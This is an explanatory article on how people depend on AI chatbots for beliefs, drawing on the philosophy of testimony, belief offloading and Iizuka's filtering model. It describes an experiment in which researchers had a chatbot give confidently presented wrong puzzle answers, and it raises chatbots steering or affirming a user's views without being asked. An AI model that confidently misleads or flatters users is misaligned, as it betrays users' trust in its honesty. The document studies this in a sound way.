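# Ways people depend on AI for their beliefs, and the questions each way raises

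## What it means to depend on an AI for a belief

A person depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a belief when she holds the belief at least partly because of an answer the system gave. The systems discussed here are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief, has long studied how people depend on each other for beliefs, and most of the vocabulary for describing dependence on AI comes from that work.

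Getting information from AI is common and growing. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) states that 38% of the report's respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. In the United States, the share of adults who ever use chatbots to search for information is 42%, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Others see AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

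Someone who reads an AI's answer and then looks the matter up is using the AI without depending on it for the belief. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used language models. Two-thirds of the users said they cross-checked answers against other kinds of source, and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Both figures are self-reports, and people may well overstate how often they check.

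### Belief, credence, testimony, defeaters

To believe something is to take it to be true. A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow is undecided, while someone with a credence of 0.95 is confident enough to pack an umbrella. The numbers are an idealisation, since few people could report theirs, but they help describe cases where an AI's answer makes a person much more confident in something she already believed.

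Philosophers use "testimony" more broadly than courts do, for any statement that a hearer takes as a reason to believe its content, such as a stranger's directions, a textbook, or a parent's account of their child's birth. By extension, AI testimony is a statement that an AI system produces and a person takes as a reason to believe its content. The term leaves open whether the system testifies in the full sense. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some scholars doubt it does, because they deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do.

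A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. Suppose a tourist believes that a museum opens on Mondays because a chatbot said so. A notice on the museum door reading "closed Mondays" is direct evidence against her belief. If she learns instead that the chatbot used a three-year-old timetable, she has no new reason to think the museum is closed on Mondays, but she has lost her reason to think it is open. Defeaters that undermine a source can weaken many beliefs at once, because they affect every other belief she took from that source.

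### Why dependence as such is no fault

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is wrong to see depending on others for beliefs as inferior to working things out alone. He began with things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to obtain.

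Hardwig's analysis uses two people, A and B, and a claim, p. A has looked into p and has good reasons to believe it. B has not looked into p but has good reason to think that A has such reasons. Hardwig argued that B's belief in p is reasonable, even if B might never be able to do the inquiry, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could master only a shrinking share of what was known. Hardwig thought that result paradoxical, and he seems right.

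Hardwig denied, though, that B's reasons are evidence for p. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and that a chain of people each vouching for the next has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Other philosophers use the word more broadly and count a reliable person's say-so as evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Hardwig conceded that this would make little difference to his argument, provided one grants that B's reasons depend on A's. The broader use is more convenient for AI, where the practical question is often how much an answer should change someone's confidence in a claim.

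Hardwig accepted that B can check up on A, within limits. B can expose a blatant quack by asking the right questions. Beyond that, B has to ask other experts whether A is any good, and so relies on them as well. A person who tried to avoid such reliance "across the board" would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who accept it.

Experts can be in the layman's position too. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. All were experimentalists, and none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Hardwig concluded that either these physicists know things without having the evidence for them,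 or the group knows these things and no single member does. He left the choice to the reader.

Hardwig also described the limits of deference. When the experts disagree and no ranking of them helps, the layman should suspend belief or admit that he is settling the matter on nonrational grounds. When he cannot find out who the experts are, he has nobody to defer to. He may also reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome or is not speaking in good faith. Hardwig observed that such suspicions matter more for a layman than for a colleague, because colleagues can test a biased person's arguments on their merits.

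So the argument shows that dependence is not irrational in general, but it doesn't show that any particular case is rational. B still needs good reasons to rely on A, and for Hardwig these were reasons to think that A had carried out the necessary inquiry. This condition is hard to apply to an AI system. A chatbot asked about housing policy usually hasn't counted building permits itself, and its answer combines what the people who counted them wrote with much other material. Marchal and colleagues, researchers at Google who start from Hardwig's point, sympathise with the view that a system's outputs can be justified even if it understands nothing, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. On that view, the user needs reasons to think the system is reliable on the kind of question she is asking, and she may have such reasons for dates but not for forecasts.

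### Following the reasons and taking the AI's word

Two people can get the same belief from the same answer and depend on the AI in different ways. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether there is a largest prime number, and it answers no and gives Euclid's proof. Multiplying the primes on any finite list together and adding one produces a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. The student works through the steps and sees that they hold. Her dependence on the AI is causal. She would not have come to the belief without it, but the proof she has checked is what now supports the belief.

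Her roommate reads the word "no" and closes the window. His dependence is evidential, because the AI's word is itself the support for his belief. If both later learn that this chatbot often gets mathematics wrong, that defeater removes his reason for the belief but not hers. Only he is epistemically dependent on the AI, in the sense of holding a belief whose support lies partly with a source whose reasons one does not have or cannot check.

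Most real cases are mixtures. A chatbot's answer might summarise five studies of a drug and explain why, taken together, they favour it. A reader can follow that reasoning and still have only the AI's word that the studies exist and found what the summary reports. It is easy to mistake understanding the argument for having checked its premises. If she reads the studies herself, she depends on the people who ran them instead of on the AI, which is the ordinary kind of dependence that Hardwig described.

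Causal dependence can matter too. A person who checks every step of a sound argument from an AI still has not checked the arguments the AI left out.

### Three standards for judging a belief

Whether a belief is rational depends on how well it fits the evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that a belief's justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence, which in the broad sense includes evidence about the source. Suppose an AI answers a certain type of yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, whether the true answer is yes or no. A person who starts with a credence of 0.5 in "yes" and hears the AI answer "yes" should move to 0.9. Someone who had good grounds for starting at 0.2 should move only to about 0.69, which is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Either person can be rational and still be wrong.

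Autonomy concerns whether the belief is the person's own. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs, though philosophers disagree over whether that requires doing the reasoning oneself or only choosing well whom to trust. Kant's maxim to think for oneself is the classic expression of the ideal, and Hardwig criticized it.

The quality of the belief system depends on everything a person believes and how those beliefs support one another. In a good system, the beliefs are accurate and consistently support one another. The system can also correct itself, because a mistaken belief tends to conflict with something the person learned elsewhere. Examining a single belief is not enough to tell whether a system can do this.

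A belief can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a man has an irregular heartbeat that his cardiologist judges harmless. He spends a month reading about the heart and concludes that the cardiologist is wrong. On almost any account of autonomy, the conclusion is his own. It is also irrational, because he trusts a month of reading over the cardiologist's years of training and has no special reason to distrust the doctor. Yet the reading also leaves him with many connected and mostly true beliefs about hearts and heart drugs, and a year later these help him notice that a pharmacist has given him the wrong pills. If he had simply accepted the diagnosis, his belief would have been rational but connected to little else he knew, and he might have taken the pills.

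### A voter and a rent cap

Suppose a voter's city is holding a ballot on a rent cap, a legal limit on how much landlords may charge or how fast they may raise the rent. She rents her flat, leans one way without being sure, and could ask the chatbot on her phone about the measure. Voters who do this are still a minority. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, based on a survey of 5,273 people three weeks before the vote. Most of that 8% had asked about candidates or issues.

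In the weeks before the ballot she asks the chatbot:

- when the city's current cap took effect;
- whether the text of the new measure covers her lease, which she has read for herself and understood differently;
- whether rent caps reduce the building of new housing;
- whether rent caps are fair;
- what she ought to be considering in the first place;
- whether the way she is leaning is right.

Over the following year she puts every other civic question that comes up to the same chatbot.

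## How the forms of dependence can be told apart

A count of the voter's messages would show that she uses her chatbot a lot, but it wouldn't distinguish looking up a date from asking what is fair. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, similarly criticizes research on students for mostly measuring how often they use AI. A student who uses it to verify citations and challenge claims she is unsure about could score the same on a frequency scale as one who begins by prompting the AI and builds a paper's whole framework on its output. Hossain sorted 382 undergraduates at a US university into four types, based on how much control they kept over the ideas and how critically they assessed the AI's output. The types were strategic (34.3%), instrumental (30.9%), dialogic (30.4%) and dependent (4.5%). Yang and Ma (2026), in *Towards a typology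 of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, found five kinds of relationship in interviews with 31 academics, ranging from abstention to "authority displacement".

Both classifications describe how a person works with AI in general. The voter could fall under more than one type in a single evening if she checked the chatbot's answer about her lease but took its word on the date. Hossain's interviewees also described moving from one type to another as they gained experience. Classifying beliefs therefore requires looking at each exchange separately, and the fullest attempt to do this so far comes from two philosophical strands of psychology and computer science.

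### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) starts from cognitive offloading, the psychologists' term for using one's body or surroundings to reduce mental effort, such as by saving passwords on a computer. The paper defines belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether or not the person intends to. It treats this as a special case because a belief, unlike a stored phone number, commits a person to something and guides what she does.

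They then state three conditions for an interaction between a person, S, and an AI system, O, to count as offloading a belief that p:

1. Dependence: S comes to believe p because of O's output. The AI's framing, synthesis or recommendation must be a "non-trivial causal factor". Merely looking up or recalling a piece of information through the AI is not enough.
2. Commitment or action: S goes on to endorse p, reason from it or act on it.
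3. Sustained conformity: S's later reasoning and actions stay in line with O's original output about p after the conversation is over.

The first condition can hold without S realising it. She can feel she made up her own mind even though the AI's wording led her to treat some considerations as decisive.

Guingrich and colleagues' first example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which grocery shop to use. It suggests Waitrose, a British supermarket with a posh reputation. She keeps shopping there, and after a while other people associate her with a posh set. She comes to see herself that way too, although she doesn't endorse the identity and might have chosen the cheaper ALDI if she had consulted her own beliefs. They compare her with a user who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and quality. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closest and is known for quality, but that ALDI,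 slightly further away, is cheaper, and the user picks ALDI. On their account, this user offloaded the search but still made the decision.

In the second example, a user wants help wording a complaint to her romantic partner. If the chatbot only drafts the message, she has offloaded a writing task. But the reply may also validate her frustration and suggest that the partner behaved inconsiderately. If she then starts an argument believing that her partner doesn't respect her, and treats that belief as settled in later decisions about the relationship, she has also offloaded a belief that she never asked the chatbot about.

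Guingrich and colleagues also describe several modes, which can occur together. A person delegates when she has the AI do the inquiry but decides for herself what to believe, as when she asks for the arguments for and against a policy. She offloads when she endorses a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps believing something because the AI keeps affirming it. Offloading is intentional if she explicitly asks for a recommendation or judgement and relies on it, and unintentional if defaults, rankings or framing steer her without her awareness. It is assisted if the AI offers possible reasons that she questions and refines, and automated if the AI gives a settled conclusion that she accepts without question. Two further distinctions concern how one offloaded belief leads to others.

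### Where the conditions fail

Guingrich and colleagues introduce their three conditions with "iff" ("if and only if"), so an interaction that fails any one of them is not belief offloading. They explain that persistence separates offloading from one-off reliance. Yet they later write that earlier stages "may already qualify as belief offloading" under the first two conditions, and a footnote describes the phenomenon as graded. Suppose a man outside a polling station asks a chatbot whether the rent cap is fair, accepts its view, votes accordingly and never thinks about the matter again. He has not offloaded a belief under the definition, though he may have under the later remark. The best fix is probably to define belief offloading by dependence and treat commitment and persistence as measures of how far it has gone.

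Persistence can also miss dependence when used as a measure, because the condition requires a person's reasoning to stay in line with the AI's original output. Someone who asks the same chatbot about rent caps every month, and changes her mind whenever its answer changes, fails the condition even though she depends heavily on the AI.

The dependence condition, by contrast, is too broad because it is purely causal. The student who checked Euclid's proof for herself depended on the chatbot only causally. Yet if she remembers the theorem and reasons from it later, she seems to meet all three conditions. The contrast between delegating and offloading gives a different result, since her belief doesn't rest on the AI's endorsement. That contrast is the better guide here because it takes into account what supports the belief.

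Guingrich and colleagues also use the dependence condition to distinguish belief offloading from ordinary testimony. They suggest that a human speaker passes on a belief that somebody already holds, while an AI generates, synthesises or frames a claim in a way the hearer would not have come up with. But people often do the same. For example, a newspaper columnist who calls a rent cap a tax on landlords gives readers a way of seeing the measure that most of them would not have thought of.

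Human speakers don't always hold the beliefs they pass on either. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) collects cases philosophers devised to show this. In one, a creationist schoolteacher who is required to teach evolution finds a fossil on a field trip. He understands the fossil record well enough to work out, correctly, that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and he tells his pupils so. He doesn't believe it, partly because he doesn't think the earth is that old, but the pupils do, and they seem to learn it from him. The philosopher Tyler Burge replies that the knowledge is spread along the chain of sources, with different people holding different pieces. Even if Burge is right about knowledge, the teacher has not passed on a belief of his own.

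The contrast also fails for AI, since a chatbot that gives the date on which a city's rent cap took effect is usually repeating something that many people already believe. Towards the end of their paper, Guingrich and colleagues instead distinguish AI from older sources by the fact that people converse with it and it adapts to each of them. This distinction is more promising, although a persuasive friend also converses with people and adapts to each of them.

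It's hard to say what p is in the grocery example. The newcomer may believe that Waitrose is the best shop for her, or she may have no opinion and go there because any shop will do. The change in how she sees herself comes from shopping there, and a footnote to the example describes her as having "offloaded the action". Acting on a suggestion is different from trusting another's judgement over one's own, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, codes them separately. The user in the comparison case believes that ALDI is cheaper, and the chatbot is that user's only source. This is ordinary epistemic dependence on the AI, but the comparison presents the case as one where no belief was offloaded.

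The partner example works better because it contains a definite belief with consequences. Even there, the chatbot suggested only that the partner had been inconsiderate, and the user herself inferred a lack of respect.

### Six things a person can hand over

The problems with the conditions suggest sorting cases by what the person hands over to the AI. The arrangement below draws on the modes just described, but none of the works discussed here proposes it.

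| What the person hands over | The voter's request |
|---|---|
| An answer | When did the city's current cap take effect? |
| Her own judgement, where she has reasons | Does the new measure cover her lease? |
| A verdict on a contested question | Are rent caps fair? Do they reduce building? |
| The framing | What ought she to be considering? |
| The upkeep of a belief she already holds | Is the way she is leaning right? |
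| A standing policy of asking | Every other civic question for a year |

When the voter asks for the date, she has no opinion of her own, and city records would show whether the answer is right. She does have an opinion about the lease, because she has read it. If the chatbot contradicts her and she defers to it, its judgement replaces hers. Whether she should defer depends on how well she read the lease, a question that doesn't arise for the date.

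Fairness is a contested question, meaning that informed people disagree about it and have no agreed way to settle who is right. The voter could test the chatbot on fifty dates and work out how often it is right. She can't score its answers about fairness the same way, because the people marking them would disagree.

Whether rent caps reduce building is a question of fact, but the effect of a cap plausibly depends on how strict it is, which buildings it exempts and how many years one waits before counting. Informed people can disagree about all of this while looking at the same figures. When they do, an AI's answer is a verdict on a contested question. If they came to agree, the AI would be giving an ordinary answer to the same question. The distinction between answers and verdicts is therefore different from the one between facts and values, and a question can move from one category to the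 other. A user may not know which kind of answer she is getting, since a chatbot can give both in the same confident tone.

When the voter asks what to consider, she may not form any belief about rent caps from the answer, but the list she gets influences what she looks up next. If it covers construction rates and landlords' incomes but leaves out how often tenants have to move, she can end up with a lopsided picture even if every later answer is accurate. Framing here means choosing which question to ask, which options and considerations count, and what words to use.

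A person who asks an AI whether her leaning is right already has a belief, which may have come from her mother or a leaflet. The AI's reply can strengthen it, weaken it or maintain it when she might otherwise have dropped it. Guingrich and colleagues' definition of offloading includes maintaining a belief, but their condition for dependence excludes these cases because it requires the person to have adopted the belief through the AI.

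The standing policy is about where her beliefs come from, rather than any single belief. Over the year, she stops choosing a source for each new question. She might have good reason to trust each answer on its own and still have reason to worry about the policy, because a slant or recurring error in the chatbot would affect all her civic beliefs together.

### What varies within each form

A person can hand over the same thing to an AI whether or not she notices that she is relying on it, whether or not she examines its output, and whether the effect on her beliefs is brief or lasting.

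Noticing is close to what Guingrich and colleagues mean by intentional offloading, but a person can ask for something deliberately and overlook part of what she gets. The user with the romantic partner meant to ask for help with wording, and may not have noticed that the reply also contained a judgement of her partner. Examination overlaps with what they call assisted offloading, a back-and-forth in which the user queries and refines the AI's output, but the two are not the same. Someone can ask a chatbot ten follow-up questions, accept each reply and examine very little, because she has compared the AI's answers only with more of its answers. A user who reads the ballot measure once alongside her lease has examined the chatbot's claim more thoroughly.

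All three features apply to framing, for example. The voter notices the framing if she asked for a list of considerations, but probably not if she asked only about building rates and the reply treated housing supply as the whole issue. She examines the list if she compares it with what tenants' and landlords' groups have published. The effect is brief if she forgets the list after the ballot, and lasting if she thinks about housing in those terms for the next ten years.

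Keeping the features separate from the forms helps clarify terms that combine them. One such term is Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement. Minimal scrutiny can occur in any of the six forms, such as when someone asks for a date and has no judgement of her own to override. A person can also let an AI's answer override her judgement after carefully checking its reasoning and finding her own mistake.

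### Four hard cases

Even with a device as simple as a calculator, a person who reads 720 on the screen and believes it is accepting an answer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that such beliefs should be classified by whether the user takes the output at face value, whatever kind of device produced it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that a technology has legitimate authority over a task because people sufficiently understand what it does and doesn't do. Most calculator users have this understanding, and they also keep control of the problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work in mathematics, draws on this point to contrast handing arithmetic to a calculator with handing over the reasoning itself.

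Suppose the voter pays 1,200 a month in rent and has worked out for herself that the cap would spare her a 5% increase. She enters 1,200 × 0.05 × 12 and gets 720, her saving over a year. If she instead asks a chatbot what the cap would save her, it may also answer 720, by assuming that her rent would rise by 8% without the cap and 3% with it. When she accepts that answer, she also accepts the chatbot's choice of assumptions, which is a matter of framing. She won't notice this unless she asks how the chatbot got the figure.

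*Position* (2026) describes how search engines exposed users to ranked lists, competing viewpoints and visible sources, whereas a chatbot merges its material into a single response. If a voter opens the third search result and believes what it says, she is depending on whoever wrote that page. The search engine has also done some framing, probably unnoticed, because it affected which pages she saw first. If she instead reads an AI summary at the top of the results and stops there, she has accepted an answer from an AI.

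An AI summary of a book can give a reader beliefs about what the book says and beliefs about its subject, and she may depend on the AI differently for each. Guingrich and colleagues mention a user who asks for an outline of Kantian ethics and, after reading a polished account, inadvertently begins to endorse the theory's conclusions. She may come to believe both that Kant thought lying was always wrong and that lying is always wrong. The first belief is an ordinary answer, which she could check against the text. The second is harder to classify, because the chatbot reported Kant's verdict without giving its own. If she believes lying is always wrong because a great philosopher did, she is deferring to Kant and relying on the AI to have reported him correctly. If she believes it because the chatbot made the theory sound like settled fact, she has treated the summary as the AI's verdict, whether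 or not it was one. A summary also leaves things out, and a reader who never opens the book can't tell whether the omitted chapters held the best objections.

In the last case, a person gets an argument from an AI, follows it and accepts it, as the student did with Euclid's proof. The survey article *Testimonial knowledge* describes a similar case, in which someone sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. A listener who believes this because of how the voice sounds has learned it by hearing the voice, even though the singer also told her so. Likewise, the student isn't taking the AI's word for the answer or for whether the proof works.

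She may have left the framing to the AI, however, because it chose which argument to present. This matters for a rent cap, where both sides can have equally good arguments, but hardly matters for Euclid's theorem, since no further argument could show a valid proof to be wrong. On the rent cap, she also still depends on the AI for any factual premise she hasn't looked up, such as how many flats the city built last year.

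### Overlaps, and the problem with sorting by subject

One exchange can involve several forms of dependence, in which case the questions raised by each form need asking. Any verdict on whether rent caps are fair has to weigh some considerations and ignore others, so it also frames the issue. If the voter was already leaning against the cap and the chatbot agrees that it is unfair, she has received both a verdict on a contested question and support for a belief she held. The verdict raises the question of whether anybody's word should settle a matter of fairness for her, and the support raises the question of whether the chatbot would have agreed just as readily if she had leaned the other way.

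Sometimes the request alone doesn't determine the form of dependence. A voter thinks a new measure doesn't cover her lease, and she asks a chatbot. If it agrees, it has helped maintain her belief. If it disagrees and she gives way, its judgement has replaced hers. She typed the same words in both cases and may have had the same purpose.

Sorting dependence by subject matter, such as health, politics and work, would be simpler. Guingrich and colleagues do this in a table that rates six domains for epistemic risk, from low-to-moderate for everyday shopping to high for politics and religion. For each domain they trace a likely course from small first effects to lasting ones. For instance, a manager who uses AI rankings of job applicants first feels more efficient and objective, and eventually absorbs the AI's criteria. The table contains predictions rather than measurements, and Guingrich and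 colleagues acknowledge that the size and direction of the effects "remain empirical questions".

The examples in the table also differ in the form of dependence, not just in subject. The manager adopts the AI's criteria, so the AI frames the decision. In the health example, a person trusts the AI's reasons over her own knowledge, so its judgement replaces hers. In the political example, a citizen asks whether a policy is justified and gets a verdict. Each form could occur with a different subject. A patient might let an AI decide which symptoms are worth mentioning to her doctor, and a manager might drop a well-founded opinion of an applicant because the AI ranked the person low. The high rating for politics may therefore reflect the kind of question in the example as much as the subject.

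A single subject can contain all six forms. A patient may ask a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, or let it talk her out of her well-founded suspicion that the drug is causing her headaches. She may ask whether three more months of life would be worth the side effects of a treatment. She may also ask what to raise at her next appointment, seek reassurance about a decision to stop taking her tablets, or consult the chatbot about every ache. The question about the dose has much more in common with one about the date of the rent cap than with the one about three more months of life, because she can check the dose in the leaflet in the packet but can't look up whether the extra months are worth it. Subject matter does affect the stakes. An error about a dose can kill and an error about the date of a rent cap rarely does, which is a reason to check the dose more carefully.

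## Accepting a single answer

A voter asks a chatbot when her city's current rent cap took effect, and she believes the date it gives. She had no prior opinion about the date, and she doesn't check it elsewhere. Whether she should believe it depends partly on what sort of source a chatbot is, which philosophers dispute. It also depends on how often the chatbot is right and how well she can spot its mistakes.

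### Speaker, instrument or neither

A chatbot answers in sentences, as a friend would, but most philosophers of testimony hold that machines cannot testify. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, traces this view to three assumptions about testifiers: they intend to tell the hearer something, others can hold them responsible for its truth, and a hearer can trust them in the way one trusts a person. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly counts automated train announcements as fake testimony. Some philosophers also require the speaker to believe what she says, although a schoolteacher can teach evolution without believing it, which is a difficulty for their view. Today's chatbots probably meet none of these requirements.

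The philosopher Christopher Green disagrees. Someone who believes a machine's statement may use the same mental abilities as when she believes a person, have the same experience, and end up with an equally well-supported belief. Green sees no need for a separate category in that case. Freiman replies that this would blur the line between people and machines, because testimony as philosophers now understand it involves intention and responsibility. Freiman also rejects the idea that a chatbot's output is the joint testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. Those people never intended to tell the user anything, and treating them as the speakers would distract from the engineers and companies responsible for the product.

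Freiman also finds it inadequate to treat the chatbot as an instrument, because theories of instruments explain how a person can rely on a needle or a warning light but explain little about relying on sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language.

Iizuka objects that this is only a rough sketch, since Freiman gives no conditions under which a technology-based belief is justified. Iizuka's own classification gives conditions that depend on whether the user takes the output at face value. If she does, she treats the chatbot as a testifier, and whether her belief is justified depends on how reliable the chatbot is and how well she screens out its errors. If she doesn't, she treats it as an instrument, which can be useful without being accurate as long as it is stable and she knows how to correct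 its readings. For example, she can tell the time from a clock that she knows always runs ten minutes fast, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

Iizuka's example of such correction is translation. ChatGPT often translated the philosophers' term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a fight or a lawsuit. A translator who has noticed this can replace the word each time and have good reason to believe the corrected translation is right. Iizuka thinks this method works better with chatbots than with people, because asking a person the same question twenty times to find out their quirks would be rude, and because millions of users can share what they discover about a chatbot. But the method works only while the quirks last, and a company may remove some and introduce others whenever it releases a new model.

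In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that redefining terms does little to answer the questions people care about, such as which of two AI systems to believe. Bell suggests keeping the concept of testimony as it is and modelling AI systems as testifiers, which means reasoning about them as if they were human speakers without claiming that they are. The approach borrows from the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. It works for a given question if the AI resembles a human speaker in the features that settle the question and has no known difference that would change the answer. A layman choosing between two human experts, for example, looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. AI systems have counterparts to all of these, and Bell thinks their lack of beliefs and intentions doesn't affect the choice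 between them.

Bell concedes that the approach is less helpful for questions about how a system's construction affects its trustworthiness, such as what kind of training it needs. The comparison with a human speaker may also be misleading when a hearer's trust rests on what the speaker stands to lose. Bell lists being vulnerable to the consequences of one's judgements among the features that only humans have. A neighbour who sends people down a closed road will hear about it afterwards, which is part of the reason people believe neighbours about roads. The company behind a chatbot has a stake in its general reputation, but nobody there suffers when the chatbot gets the date of one city's rent cap wrong.

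On nearly every view, the voter's belief about the date is in good order only if the chatbot is reliable about such dates or she can correct for its errors. This is so either way, whether the chatbot counts as an instrument or a speaker. The classification matters more for whether she also needs evidence of that reliability before she believes the chatbot. Ernest Sosa, whose account of instruments Freiman and Iizuka both discuss, holds that people may trust their senses without argument but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. Some philosophers think people may also trust speakers without argument. If a chatbot is a speaker, or enough like one, the voter might be entitled to believe it without such evidence.

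### Believing a stranger

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) introduces this dispute with the example of a closed road. Suppose you hear about the closure from a friend who is truthful and usually right about such things. Almost everyone agrees that you may believe the friend. Now suppose you hear it instead from a new neighbour you have never met before, and you have no evidence either way about the neighbour's reliability. Reductionists, who usually trace their position to David Hume, say that you may not yet believe the neighbour, because you first need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. They call themselves reductionists because they think the support testimony gives reduces to support from other sources, such as memory, perception and inference. Anti-reductionists say that you may believe the neighbour as long as you have no reason for doubt (a "defeater"),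 such as a sign that the neighbour is joking.

Fricker, a reductionist, thinks it is gullible to presume that a speaker is trustworthy. On her account, the hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker made the claim. A friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, mistaken or telling the truth, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is both sincere and competent. A user can readily ask whether a chatbot is competent. Sincerity doesn't apply to it as easily, but the user can ask something similar about the company, such as whether it trained the system to be accurate or merely to sound helpful.

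Anti-reductionism seems more favourable to the voter, but it may not help her much. A common defence of the view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. Because this defence is about people, it gives no reason to trust a machine in the same way. She has probably also read warnings that chatbots make mistakes. A general warning is a weak reason for doubt, because people make mistakes too and we don't stop believing them for that reason. It becomes a strong one if mistakes are common on the kind of question she is asking, so even on this view she needs some idea of how common they are.

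DuVall concludes that language models are not credible as ordinary testifiers under reductionist, anti-reductionist or mixed views of testimony, and that a belief formed merely on a model's say-so is therefore unjustified. DuVall allows that a model can be a credible expert in the right conditions. The conclusion about say-so doesn't cover a user who has checked 50 of a chatbot's dates against city records and found 48 of them right, because she also has evidence of its accuracy. Even a strict reductionist should let her believe the next date with a credence of about 0.96. Few users check a chatbot this way, but published tests of the models can partly substitute for such checks.

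### What a good filter would do

A user can also do well with a less reliable chatbot if she is good at rejecting its false answers. The philosopher Adam Carter defends an optimistic anti-reductionism about ChatGPT on these grounds, and Iizuka uses a simple model to show how much this filtering could help. In the model, the chatbot's answers are true with probability a, and the user judges correctly whether an answer is true with probability b. She believes the answers she judges true and ignores the rest.

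Take 100 answers, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9. Sixty of them are true, and she believes 54 of those. Forty are false, and she believes 4 of those. She has accepted 58 answers, of which 54 are true, or about 93%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an accepted answer is true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The percentage of accepted answers that are true equals the number of true answers the person accepts divided by the total number they accept. If they accept true answers much more often than false ones, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time can give them beliefs that are right 93% of the time.

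The model assumes that she is equally good at recognising truths and falsehoods. Dropping this assumption takes two numbers, t for the share of true answers she accepts and f for the share of false answers she accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is true becomes

at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Iizuka's formula is the special case where t = b and f = 1 − b. The general version is easier to read as odds. Before filtering, the odds that an answer is true are a to 1 − a, and filtering multiplies them by t/f. In Iizuka's example this ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 13.5 to 1. If t and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and filtering doesn't change the odds. For example, if a suspicious user rejects half of the true answers and half of the false ones, the answers she accepts are no more likely to be true than if she had accepted them all.

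Filtering also leads the user to ignore some true answers, a drawback the formula leaves out. This matters more as chatbots improve. If a = 0.95 and b is still 0.9, then out of 100 answers she ignores, on average, 9.5 true ones and 4.5 false ones, so about two thirds of the answers she ignores are true.

Iizuka doesn't claim that people can filter a chatbot's answers well. People can't respond directly to whether an answer is true, only to signs that tend to go with truth or falsehood, and a chatbot may not give the same signs as a person. For example, a person who is unsure of a date might hesitate or change the subject. Iizuka adds that users who unconsciously treat the chatbot as human may apply the wrong filter. How well people do in practice is an empirical question, and there was too little evidence to answer it when Iizuka wrote the paper in 2023.

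### What people accept from a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) supply some of that evidence in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, ran three experiments, and pooled the data from 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10.

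In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and behaved normally except when a participant asked about the puzzle. It then gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation, and it presented the wrong answers confidently. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

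In the general formula, t is 0.927 and f is 0.798. The chatbot's answers were true half the time, so a = 0.5, and the share of accepted answers that were true was 0.927 / (0.927 + 0.798), or about 0.54. People's filtering therefore raised accuracy only from 50% to about 54%. The ratio t/f was about 1.16, compared with 9 in Iizuka's example.

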